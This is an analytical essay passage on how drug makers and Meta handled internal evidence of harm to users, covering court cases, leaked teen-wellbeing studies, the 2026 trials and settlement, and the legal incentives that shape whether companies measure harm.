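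Wyeth had a respectable defence. It had corresponded with the FDA about the label for years, submitting revised warnings in 1988 that the agency had suggested, and in 1996 the agency told it to keep the current wording on arterial injection. Wyeth argued that it could not obey both Vermont's law and the FDA, and that a jury should not overrule an expert agency. It also blamed the physician assistant, who had exceeded the recommended dose and carried on after Levine complained of pain.

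The Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three. FDA regulations let a maker strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have acted alone, and nothing showed that the agency would have refused the change. The majority held that the maker bears responsibility for its label "at all times". The new information that justifies such a change can include new analyses of data the FDA already has, according to the copy of the opinions at law.co. Twenty amputations over four decades may look like isolated accidents as the reports come in, but a company that never analyzes them together can still be at fault for failing to warn.

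A regulator's refusal to approve a warning can still protect a company. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), which concerned another Merck drug, the Court held that a maker relying on this defence must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the maker it would not approve one.

### What investors must hear

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered whether a company can keep quiet about reports of harm until they are statistically significant, the conventional test of whether a result is more than chance. Matrixx sold Zicam, a nasal cold remedy containing zinc, and the Zicam brand brought in about 70 percent of the company's sales. According to the investors' complaint, doctors and researchers began telling the company in 1999 about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using the remedy.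 By late 2003, one group had presented about ten cases at a medical meeting, and users had begun to sue.

Matrixx meanwhile told investors to expect strong growth. In a regulatory filing it mentioned product liability claims as a possibility, without disclosing that a user had already sued. When the press reported an FDA inquiry, the company called any suggestion that Zicam caused loss of smell completely unfounded. The share price fell sharply after a television programme covered the story in February 2004, and investors sued for fraud.

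The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the company's argument that a handful of reports can't matter to a reasonable investor unless they are statistically significant. The company had a practical point, since drug makers receive reports constantly, most of them mean little, and publishing them all would make the important ones hard to find. But the Court observed that doctors and the FDA act on evidence short of statistical significance, so investors may reasonably care about it too. For rare harms, a significance test may be impossible because the reports come without a count of users. Whether reports matter to investors depends on their source, content and context. These came from medical professionals, had a plausible biological explanation and threatened the company's main product.

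The Court did not require companies to publish every complaint. The existence of adverse-event reports is not enough by itself to make them important to investors, and securities law imposes no general duty to disclose even important information. The duty arises when silence would make something the company has said misleading. Matrixx would have been in a much better legal position if it had said nothing about growth or the safety of Zicam. The ruling decided only that the suit could go ahead, so no court had found that Zicam had harmed anyone's sense of smell or that Matrixx had committed fraud. In June 2009, before the case reached the Court, the FDA warned people to stop using the nasal products, citing more than 130 reports, and Matrixx took them off the market.

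## Meta's internal studies of teenagers and how they became public

No American law required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to report what its researchers learned about teenagers. Drug makers, by contrast, must report serious reactions to their drugs. Meta surveyed tens of thousands of users from 2018 on, and outsiders saw most of the results only because employees copied them or opposing lawyers demanded them.

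An online catalogue called Meta's Internal Research now lists 31 of these studies. Its makers announced it in After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, where they also argue that social media does widespread direct harm to adolescents. Because whistleblowers and lawyers chose which studies became public, the catalogue is a poor guide to what Meta's research found on average, but a better guide to what information people inside the company had, and when.

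The studies differed in what they could prove. Some asked users what had happened to them, or what they thought had caused it. Others matched survey answers with usage logs. This method can show that heavy users feel worse, but not whether the app made them feel worse or feeling worse led them to use it more. Only a randomised experiment can distinguish between these explanations. Meta ran experiments on hiding like counts and on giving up Facebook.

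### What teenagers said about their bodies

In 2019 Instagram's researchers surveyed 2,503 teenagers aged 13 to 17. One in five said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. The researchers also asked those who had felt bad in a particular way whether the feeling had started on Instagram. Of those who had felt unattractive, 41 percent said yes, as did 10 percent of those who had felt down or depressed and 6 percent of those who had wanted to kill themselves. These figures come from a brief by school districts suing Meta, *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), which cites the original slides and the researchers' sworn testimony.

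The line newspapers quoted most, "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", came from a larger survey of 22,410 users.

Meta replied in September 2021 that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had trouble with body image, not to all girls. Meta was right, and the difference is large. If half of all girls have such trouble, one in three of them is one in six of all girls. Meta also pointed out that on eleven other problems, such as loneliness, more of the girls who struggled said that Instagram helped than said that it hurt. Those benefits don't cancel the finding on body image, just as a painkiller that helps most patients still needs a warning about the few it injures. Meta said that about 1 percent of everyone surveyed had had suicidal thoughts that they traced to Instagram. That is about 25 teenagers in the sample of 2,503, and the same rate among a million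 teenage users would be 10,000.

The more basic objection is that the surveys could not show that Instagram caused anyone's distress, because they recorded only what teenagers believed had caused it. Someone who is miserable at midnight, and is usually on Instagram then, may well connect the two whether or not the app is to blame. But under drug-safety rules a patient's suspicion is enough to start an inquiry, and Meta's own staff had collected hundreds of such suspicions from teenagers.

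### One week on Instagram

In 2021 Instagram surveyed some 238,000 users about what they had experienced on the app in the past seven days. The survey, called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), asked about events rather than causes. Among users under 16, 13 percent reported receiving unwanted sexual advances, 26 percent reported seeing hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth reported feeling worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts.

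Teenagers can report whether a stranger recently propositioned them much more reliably than they can explain why they are depressed. The survey still had the usual weaknesses, including that people may misdate what they remember. Meta's spokesman objected that it covered users worldwide and gave no precise definition of an unwanted advance. The lack of a definition would matter if Meta had been counting crimes, but young users' own judgement is close to the right definition for finding out how often they receive advances they don't want.

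The results looked nothing like Meta's public statistics, in which content that broke its rules was very rare. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had come back to advise Instagram on safety, argued that the gap showed Meta's definitions were off. They may have been, but the two measures would differ even with perfect definitions, because Meta's statistics counted views and BEEF counted people. Suppose that one view in 2,000 shows bullying and that a teenager looks at 2,000 posts a week. If the bullying is spread evenly, her chance of seeing at least one such post is

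1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 63 percent

A company could truthfully report that bullying made up 0.05 percent of the content viewed on its platform while nearly two thirds of its users encountered it every week. Chatbot companies likewise choose whether to report distress as a share of messages or as a share of users.

### Counting "problematic use"

Definitions mattered even more when Meta tried to count what some employees called addiction and the company called problematic use. Meta's definition required a person to report, "very often" or "all the time," both guilt or a lack of control over using Facebook and damage to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. The school districts' brief describes several attempts to measure this or something similar.

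| Year | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 Facebook users in the US, with a month of usage data | 3.1% severe problematic use, 55% mild |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% problematic use |
| 2023 | 4,000 American teenagers, over a school year | 37% often used Instagram without meaning to or out of habit; 28% had trouble controlling their use |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | Nearly 40% and 20% of the young people on the same two measures |

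Meta had rewritten the questions and added countries, so the rise from 3.1 to 12.5 percent doesn't mean that the problem quadrupled in a year. A company that wants a low number can often get one honestly through its choice of questions, which is a good reason to ask for the questions along with the results.

Meta published the 3.1 percent figure, describing it as an upper bound. The districts call that false because the figure left out the 55 percent with milder trouble. Meta could reply that mild trouble is not what most people mean by problematic use. "Upper bound" was harder to defend after the 2019 survey, and the districts allege that Meta never disclosed that survey's result. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already received the 2018 figures by email. He said in his deposition that 3 percent of billions is millions of people.

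### Hiding the likes

In 2019, Instagram began a test called Project Daisy, which hid the like counts on other people's posts from some users in several countries. Those users could still see the likes on their own posts. The idea was that teenagers would compare themselves with others less if they couldn't see those counts.

Because this was an experiment, it could show what effect hiding the counts had. In 2020 employees told Zuckerberg that they had seen no change in overall measures of wellbeing. They recommended hiding the counts anyway, partly because the press and parents would take it as a sign that the company cared. In May 2021 Instagram made hidden counts an optional setting, saying that some people had found them helpful and others annoying. State attorneys general later alleged that hiding the counts had reduced negative social comparison in the tests, and that Meta chose not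 to hide them for everyone in order to protect engagement and revenue.

Both accounts of the results could be true, because less comparison might not change a broad measure of wellbeing within a few months. The test may also have been too weak, since a girl who can't see the like counts still knows that her classmates can see the counts on her posts. By making the setting optional, Meta left it to the teenagers who minded the counts most to turn them off, which is a lot to expect of them. In the Daisy test, hiding like counts had no large effect on average, but the test did not cover Instagram's other features.

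### Project Mercury

Mercury went further by having people stop using the product. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) and other reports date the study to 2020. Other dates turn up because Meta designed the study in late 2019 and the pilot results appear in a slide deck from September 2020, according to documents cited in the districts' brief.

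Meta planned to ask a random group of people to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month while another group kept using them as usual. It hired the survey firm Nielsen and meant to combine questionnaires with its own logs and data from people's phones. Its researchers wanted to improve on outside research and called the study one of their first attempts to measure cause and effect. In the pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the districts, Meta then halted the project.

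These results are narrower than the headlines suggested. The pilot finding was about one week without Facebook, not a month without Instagram. The brief does not identify the participants as teenagers, or include how many took part or how large the improvement was.

Meta's internal explanation was that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers. KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports that Meta still considers the method flawed. The objection has some force, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and a study can't hide this with a placebo as a drug trial can. If they have read that Facebook makes them unhappy, they may expect to feel better without it and say that they do.

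But Meta knew about this problem when it designed the study, and it affects every experiment of this kind. A fuller trial could have asked people beforehand what they expected, or checked their answers against the phone data. So the objection was a reason to run the full study rather than stop it. Colleagues also doubted the objection. Nick Clegg, then a senior policy executive, asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect, and a staff member wrote that "the nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison".

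A much larger experiment supports the direction of Mercury's result. A team of academics and Meta employees, including Guess and Kim, had people deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The comparison groups deactivated for only the first week, which helped to rule out effects of the deactivation itself, according to Northeastern Global News. Nearly 20,000 Facebook users and 15,500 Instagram users took part. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week groups did better than the comparison groups by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.060 would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. This effect is small, but it is an average over adults and could hide a larger effect on some of them. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram gain came mainly from women under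 25.

This experiment also complicates the charge that Meta avoided the question. In the same autumn that it halted Mercury, Meta was helping outsiders run a bigger trial of the same thing. However, that project was mainly about politics, and its results on mood took years to appear. Merck, by contrast, had placebo trials of Vioxx under way that could prove it wrong sooner.

In December 2020 a senator asked Facebook in writing whether it was able to determine if greater use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety. Facebook answered no for both. The districts call these answers lies. Meta could fairly say that Mercury had not tested teenage girls, and that its teen surveys had collected opinions rather than correlations. But the senator had asked what the company was *able* to determine. Two years earlier it had matched 20,000 survey answers with usage data,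 and nothing obvious stopped it from doing the same for girls.

### How the studies got out

Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of internal pages before she left Facebook in 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them that September, and she testified in the Senate in October. Harvard's Shorenstein Center (2023) counted 19 internal studies bearing on teenagers' health among the papers. Haugen's lawyers also made eight disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. They alleged that Facebook had misled its investors, a claim similar to the one investors made in *Matrixx*, the Zicam case.

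Meta responded by publishing some of the slides with its own annotations. In them it corrected overstatements, including the one about one in three girls, but the annotations also embarrassed the researchers. One testified that a note about possible speculation made it sound "like I was just guessing". Another accepted that the company had to contest the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility for bad experiences it could do more to limit. Meta seems to have had a good answer to the claim that it had proof of harm, but a much weaker explanation of why it had not followed up.

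In November 2023, Béjar made public the BEEF results and an email in which he had warned Zuckerberg about them. In September 2025, two former researchers on Meta's virtual-reality products, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children using those products. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality, and alleged that a manager ordered the team to delete the record. Meta said the allegations used a few examples to create a false narrative. It said that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since 2022, and that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. But the complaint was about what lawyers allowed researchers to ask and record,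 which the number of approved studies doesn't show.

Legal discovery has since produced more material than the whistleblowers did, including sworn testimony. The school districts' brief, filed in November 2025, argues their side of the case. Its most striking quotation comes from a chat in which an employee called Instagram a drug and said "we're basically pushers". The remark is good evidence of that employee's opinion but does little to show that the opinion is true.

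Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California handled such material more cautiously in a parallel suit by 29 states. In her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote that "at least some employees" believed the platforms cultivated compulsive use, and she left it to a trial to decide whether Meta's public denials were deceptive. Her order also includes an exchange from Zuckerberg's deposition in which a lawyer asked whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, and he said "Yes". A plaintiff is unlikely to get a plainer admission of actual knowledge, though it covers only the existence of the problem and not its cause.

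### Research after the leak

Haugen could copy so much because Facebook let staff read widely across its internal network. In October 2021 the company closed some of its internal discussion groups on safety to employees who didn't work on safety. This made leaks less likely, but it also made an engineer changing Instagram's feed less likely to come across a study of how the feed affected girls.

Lawyers also became more involved in the research. The year-long study of 4,000 teenagers went ahead in 2023 only after Meta's senior leadership had resolved a "legal escalation". The study was called Meta & Youth Social Emotional Trends, or MYST. One employee asked for a duller name because a cute acronym would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked.

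A long fight over four documents concerns how far Meta's lawyers went. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 under its consumer-protection law, and Meta handed over the documents but later demanded them back as privileged. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers out of court, unless it used the advice to further a crime or fraud. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when other suits over teenagers' mental health were already under way.

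Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court described four Meta documents in her October 23, 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. Another concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the last concerned changes to a presentation for executives on harmful content. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to produce the documents. She added in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers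 tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, and in July the District's Court of Appeals declined to step in. The court held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable" error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which does not mean it agreed with her.

Two courts in California read the same four documents and upheld Meta's attorney-client privilege over them. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the federal magistrate judge, who upheld the privilege because he found that Meta had not destroyed or irreversibly altered evidence. The proposed cuts to the MYST study plan were never made. The slides did include lawyers' edits, but Meta had kept the earlier versions, and the judge ordered it to hand them over so that the plaintiffs could compare the texts. He wrote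 that his ruling would lose its basis if those versions did not exist.

The courts disagreed mainly about law. Williams applied a local rule that also covers "misconduct" short of crime or fraud, while the magistrate judge looked for lost evidence. The magistrate judge's approach is more practical in one respect, because it gets the research to the other side without exposing every conversation with a lawyer. Lawyers also have a legitimate role in editing research. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), from the business groups U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, argues that lawyers routinely flag loose wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. The slide about one in three girls had this kind of wording, and a careful lawyer would have improved it. That role does not extend to deleting the finding about the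 girls altogether because an investigator might read it.

In August 2026 Gonzalez Rogers took a view less favourable to Meta, which wanted to stop Sattizahn from testifying that its lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. She refused a blanket ban, although she doubted that his work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and so not privileged. Even where a lawyer's instruction is privileged, a researcher can usually still describe what the report contained before the change.

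That remedy works only if there was a report to change. The state court in Los Angeles, one of the two that upheld the privilege, held that it covers a lawyer's advice on how to direct future research, as long as the company doesn't destroy or conceal evidence. If a lawyer persuades a team to drop a question before anyone has asked it, there is no earlier version to compare, and the company has broken no rule about evidence. The FDA could still order a drug maker in the same position to run the study.

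## Meta in court: internal research as evidence, and its effect on the will to measure

In 2026 three juries saw internal documents from Meta. Two found against the company in March, and Meta settled the third case in August, a little over a week into the trial. The legal claims differed, so the documents had to prove different things in each case.

### Los Angeles: negligence and failure to warn

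The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

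Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the design of the apps, including endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. They showed the jury a document about winning over teenagers by bringing them in "as tweens". According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. Both documents are about growth, not wellbeing, and a company that never studied harm would still produce documents like them.

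Meta answered that K.G.M. had a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her troubles. But she only had to prove that Meta's negligence was a substantial factor in those troubles.

Press accounts of the verdict made the finding about Meta's knowledge sound stronger than it was. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, reported that the jury determined the companies "knew" their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, for minors. But the question in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) was whether Meta knew *or should reasonably have known* this, so jurors could answer yes without finding that Meta actually knew. The Judicial Council of California's model form for such cases, *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability* (2023), offers the same two alternatives.

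The punitive damages come closer to a finding of actual knowledge. On a second *Verdict Form*, the jury found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for ordinary damages, that Meta had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the award in June, citing evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors, as quoted by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., in *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Conscious disregard requires knowing about the danger, so the internal documents probably mattered more for the $3 million in punitive damages than for the $3 million in ordinary damages.

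Under California's Civil Code, a corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed the misconduct, authorised it or later approved it. It therefore matters a good deal how far up the company a research finding was reported.

Kuhl also refused a new trial and rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as Huamani (2026) reported in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform*. The case was a bellwether, or test case, for some 2,000 others, but its verdict does not bind their juries.

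### New Mexico: misleading consumers

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had broken consumer-protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023 after an undercover investigation into child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram.

Internal messages are useful for a claim like that mainly as a contrast with what the company told the public. New Mexico used them to argue that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). Trial testimony revealed, for example, that Meta encrypted chats by default although people inside the company had warned that this would make it harder to investigate child predators.

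The jury deliberated for less than a day and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation. The total implies 75,000 violations. Unlike K.G.M., the state did not have to trace a particular child's injury to Meta's conduct, and the penalty was more than sixty times her award.

In a second phase, a judge without a jury considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. This claim depends less on what Meta said than on how much harm there was. In principle, then, a survey of how many teenagers had a bad experience in the past week is better evidence for it than an embarrassing email. In August the court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people, bringing the total of the two awards to $942 million.

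Torrez also wanted an order making Meta verify ages, remove predators and stop minors from sending encrypted messages. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, a discussion published by Hendrix (2026), the lawyer Matthew Lawrence said the judge declined to order structural changes for fear of their effect on the market.

### Oakland: what Instagram's head was shown

The federal trial in Oakland began on August 18 before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. All 29 states in the suit accused Meta of breaking federal law by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Four of them (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) also accused it of designing its apps to hook young users and of misleading consumers about safety, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

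Internal research was central to the deception claim. MLex (2026) reported that the states showed the jury documents they said proved Meta knew only a small share of teenagers were adopting its safety tools. One of these tools was Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling. The states argued that Meta found out the tool was not working, kept that quiet, and did not make it the default for teenagers until late 2024, a year after they had sued. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* called this sequence the states' theory of the case in miniature. It is good evidence for a deception claim because a measurement of the feature can be compared with public statements about the same feature. A survey of teenagers' moods would be much harder to match to anything Meta had said.

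On August 25 the states called Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, to testify. Colorado's lawyer, Jason Slothouber, asked him about a presentation on youth wellbeing that employees had prepared in July 2023 for him and other Instagram leaders. After Meta's in-house lawyers reviewed the slides, employees discussed the changes in messages, mentioning "litigation risk" and a wish to avoid "more facebook files", according to the Daily Journal. The Facebook Files was the Wall Street Journal's name for its stories based on Frances Haugen's documents. In another chat that year, employees complained that lawyers were redacting critical information about teen safety before it reached Mosseri.

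Mosseri testified that it was "news to me" that a company lawyer had told staff to limit certain data they showed him, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Slothouber pressed him on whether employees had limited the data to reduce his legal exposure. He replied that he had always told his teams he wanted to understand how things worked, and that he could not think of a time when he had "encouraged people to bring less information to me", according to Good Morning America.

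His account and the messages are compatible, since staff can shield an executive without being asked. If that happened, it might protect Mosseri personally, and in a case like K.G.M.'s it might make punitive damages harder to win. It would help Meta less against an ordinary negligence claim, where what the company should have known is enough. It would also mean that Mosseri was making decisions about Instagram from an edited version of the findings, while the staff who understood them had no power to change the product.

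The jury never got to weigh any of this. Meta and the states announced a settlement the next day, before Zuckerberg had testified.

### What Meta agreed to

Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, put the guaranteed part at $12 billion. That averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable restrictions and payments.

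According to PPC Land (2026), Gonzalez Rogers signed the deal on August 26 as a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce like any other order. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists the changes to the apps. Users under 18 will get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must also stop showing them like counts.

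Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. No court has decided whether it deceived the public about Instagram as the 29 states alleged. The judgment sets no standard of care that another platform or a chatbot company could breach, and Lawrence pointed out that it contains no duty of care even for Meta. He expects the company to argue in later cases that it met its obligations under the settlement and need not do more. He doubts this argument would bind a court but thinks it might carry some weight. The settlement does not cover chatbots, including Meta's own. Suits by individuals and school districts can continue.

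The deal's independent auditor is the part that bears most on research. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose the auditor jointly. The auditor can see Meta's raw data, internal documents and communications, and can talk to its staff, as far as necessary to evaluate Meta's compliance with the deal. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Former Meta employees turned whistleblowers consider the auditor a key element of the deal, and New Mexico had not managed to get anything similar, according to Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*.

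It is less clear what the auditor will measure. Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the audit will cover how effective the safety features are. Lawrence, who read the judgment a day after it came out, thought the audit would cover only whether Meta had done what it promised, not whether compulsive use had gone down. On his reading, the auditor could confirm that every teenager got the two-hour limit without finding out whether any slept better. Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, said the judgment neither requires nor rules out measures of actual harm. The auditor and the committee are to agree on a work plan within the first 90 days, and that plan will probably matter more than the judgment's wording.

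The public may learn little either way. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, said it seems that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, any summary they publish may leave out the figures a parent would most want to see. Outside researchers get no access to the data through the audit. Meta's announcement mentioned an independent research foundation to which it would donate data, but Cooper "searched far and wide" in the settlement for such a commitment and did not find one. Meta may set up the foundation anyway, but if it doesn't, the states would struggle to show that it had broken a term of the settlement.

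The settlement also bars Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. If a future internal study found that the time limit does not improve teenagers' sleep, a press release saying it does could violate a court order. The states wanted this restriction, but it also gives Meta's lawyers a reason to question whether anyone should run the study.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

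Much of the evidence against Meta existed because Meta had asked its users questions that no law required it to ask. If it had not asked, the plaintiffs would have had less evidence. Other companies may therefore choose not to study whether their products harm users, which is an old worry in product law. In 1997, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that chemical makers had good reason not to test their products, because victims could not win without evidence of harm.

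Meta's record fits this argument only in part. Employees did edit slides with lawsuits and leaks in mind. Six whistleblowers, including the former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn, alleged that the company manipulated, revised and deleted work on youth safety, which Meta denies. But in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Sattizahn said they had never alleged a "blanket" ban on research. And in 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, it was surveying tens of thousands of teenagers. The threat of liability seems to have affected how staff wrote up findings, and who read them, more than whether they did research. This could be wrong, because nobody outside Meta can count the studies that staff never proposed.

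Children under 13 are a clearer case. The federal privacy law in the Oakland trial covers a general-audience service only if the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting a child's data, so a company can avoid obligations by not asking users' ages. Arturo Béjar, the former Instagram adviser, told the jury that Meta had taken a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to these children (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Mosseri defended Meta's record on children's safety and privacy when he testified.

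An invented example shows when a company can save money by not measuring harm. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a product harms its users, measuring is free, and a $4 million repair would remove all liability. If the company measures and finds harm, it repairs the product, because it would owe more than $4 million if it knew of the harm and did nothing. If it never measures, it owes only $2 million for any harm, because plaintiffs can't prove much.

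| | Expected cost if ignorance limits liability to 2 | Expected cost if the law treats the company as knowing, with liability of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never measure | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Measure, and repair if there is harm | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |

In the first column the company saves 0.6 by not measuring, so it doesn't measure. In the second it saves 1.8 by measuring. Its decision depends on how much it would owe for harm it had chosen not to discover, rather than on the penalty for known harm. If a legislature raised that penalty from 10 to 100 and left the 2 unchanged, the company would make the same decision.

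Measuring can be the cheaper choice even if courts don't catch every company. Suppose a court treats the company as knowing only some of the time, and otherwise holds it liable for 2. If the chance of being treated as knowing is one in four, the company's average liability is 4, the same as the cost of the repair, so measuring is cheaper at any higher chance.

The Los Angeles verdict gives a rough idea of how the law treats harms like K.G.M.'s. The jury could have found Meta liable for the $3 million in compensation based on what it should have known. Only the punitive half of the award required something close to real awareness. If ignorance had halved Meta's liability, the liability in the example would fall from 10 to 5. Not measuring would then cost 1.5, still a little more than the 1.2 for measuring and repairing. One verdict under appeal can't support much more than this rough estimate,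 and without any internal documents the jury might not even have agreed that Meta should have known.

Deception claims give a company more reason to stay ignorant, because it can't contradict data it doesn't have. But the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company that advertises its product as safe without having checked may face legal action for not checking. The state suits against OpenAI include a complaint that it gave unfounded assurances of safety.

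The incentive to measure in this example fails when harm is unlikely. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 percent and a proper study costs 0.3. Even with liability of 10, never measuring has an expected cost of only 0.1. Measuring has an expected cost of 0.34, which is 0.3 for the study plus 1 percent of the 4 that a repair would cost. The company would measure only if its liability for undiscovered harm were above 34. This gap is serious for chatbots, because a new version might have a small chance of pushing some users into a delusion or worse. Making companies pay for what they should have known will not, on its own, lead them to look for harms they think are unlikely.

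### Making it worthwhile to look

A legal duty to test would take the choice away from the company. The FDA can already impose such a duty on drug makers. For a rare but grave danger, it may be the only one of the usual proposals that works, because it doesn't depend on the company's own calculation of whether testing is worthwhile.

The case against mandatory testing is that whoever writes the questions largely decides the answer, as Meta's differing counts of problematic use suggest. A company required to test could choose a small sample, a short trial and a vague measure of wellbeing, then truthfully report finding nothing. To prevent that, a regulator must be able to judge a study's design before it starts. Cooper said that no American regulator has that expertise and authority over technology companies. Tests also cost a new company with ten employees proportionally far more than they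 cost Meta.

Requiring companies to publish their results also raises legal and economic problems. Companies already argue that American laws requiring them to disclose information about outside assessments compel speech and so violate the First Amendment. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law disagrees with them, but thinks the attorneys general got more by settling than legislatures could have got by passing laws. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that firms may gather more information about risks when they are free to withhold bad results. Requiring companies to publish without also requiring them to test could therefore leave everyone knowing less.

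Another proposal is to protect research that a company acts on. In the example, a repair removed all liability, but in practice a study may also help people who have already been hurt. Suppose 6 of the 10 in liability is for injuries that happened before the study was finished. Measuring and repairing then costs 0.3 × (4 + 6) = 3.0, the same as never measuring, so the company has no reason to measure. If the law halved the liability for those earlier injuries when a company measured and made the repair, the cost would fall to 0.3 × (4 + 3) = 2.1.

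American law already does something similar. Under rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, but courts have mostly let plaintiffs use the investigation that led to the repair. The Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly.

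But the agency's policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, the kind at issue with suicidal or deluded users. If the law fully protected such research, injured people would lose some of their best evidence, and any reduction in what the company owed would come out of their compensation. Someone would also have to decide whether the company had done enough in response to its research. Instagram responded to its research on like counts by adding an optional setting, and a generous judge might have accepted that as acting on the findings. A narrower rule seems easier to defend. It would protect a company from punitive damages if the company measured harm, told a regulator and made a real change within a fixed time. The company would still owe compensation, and its studies would remain available as evidence.

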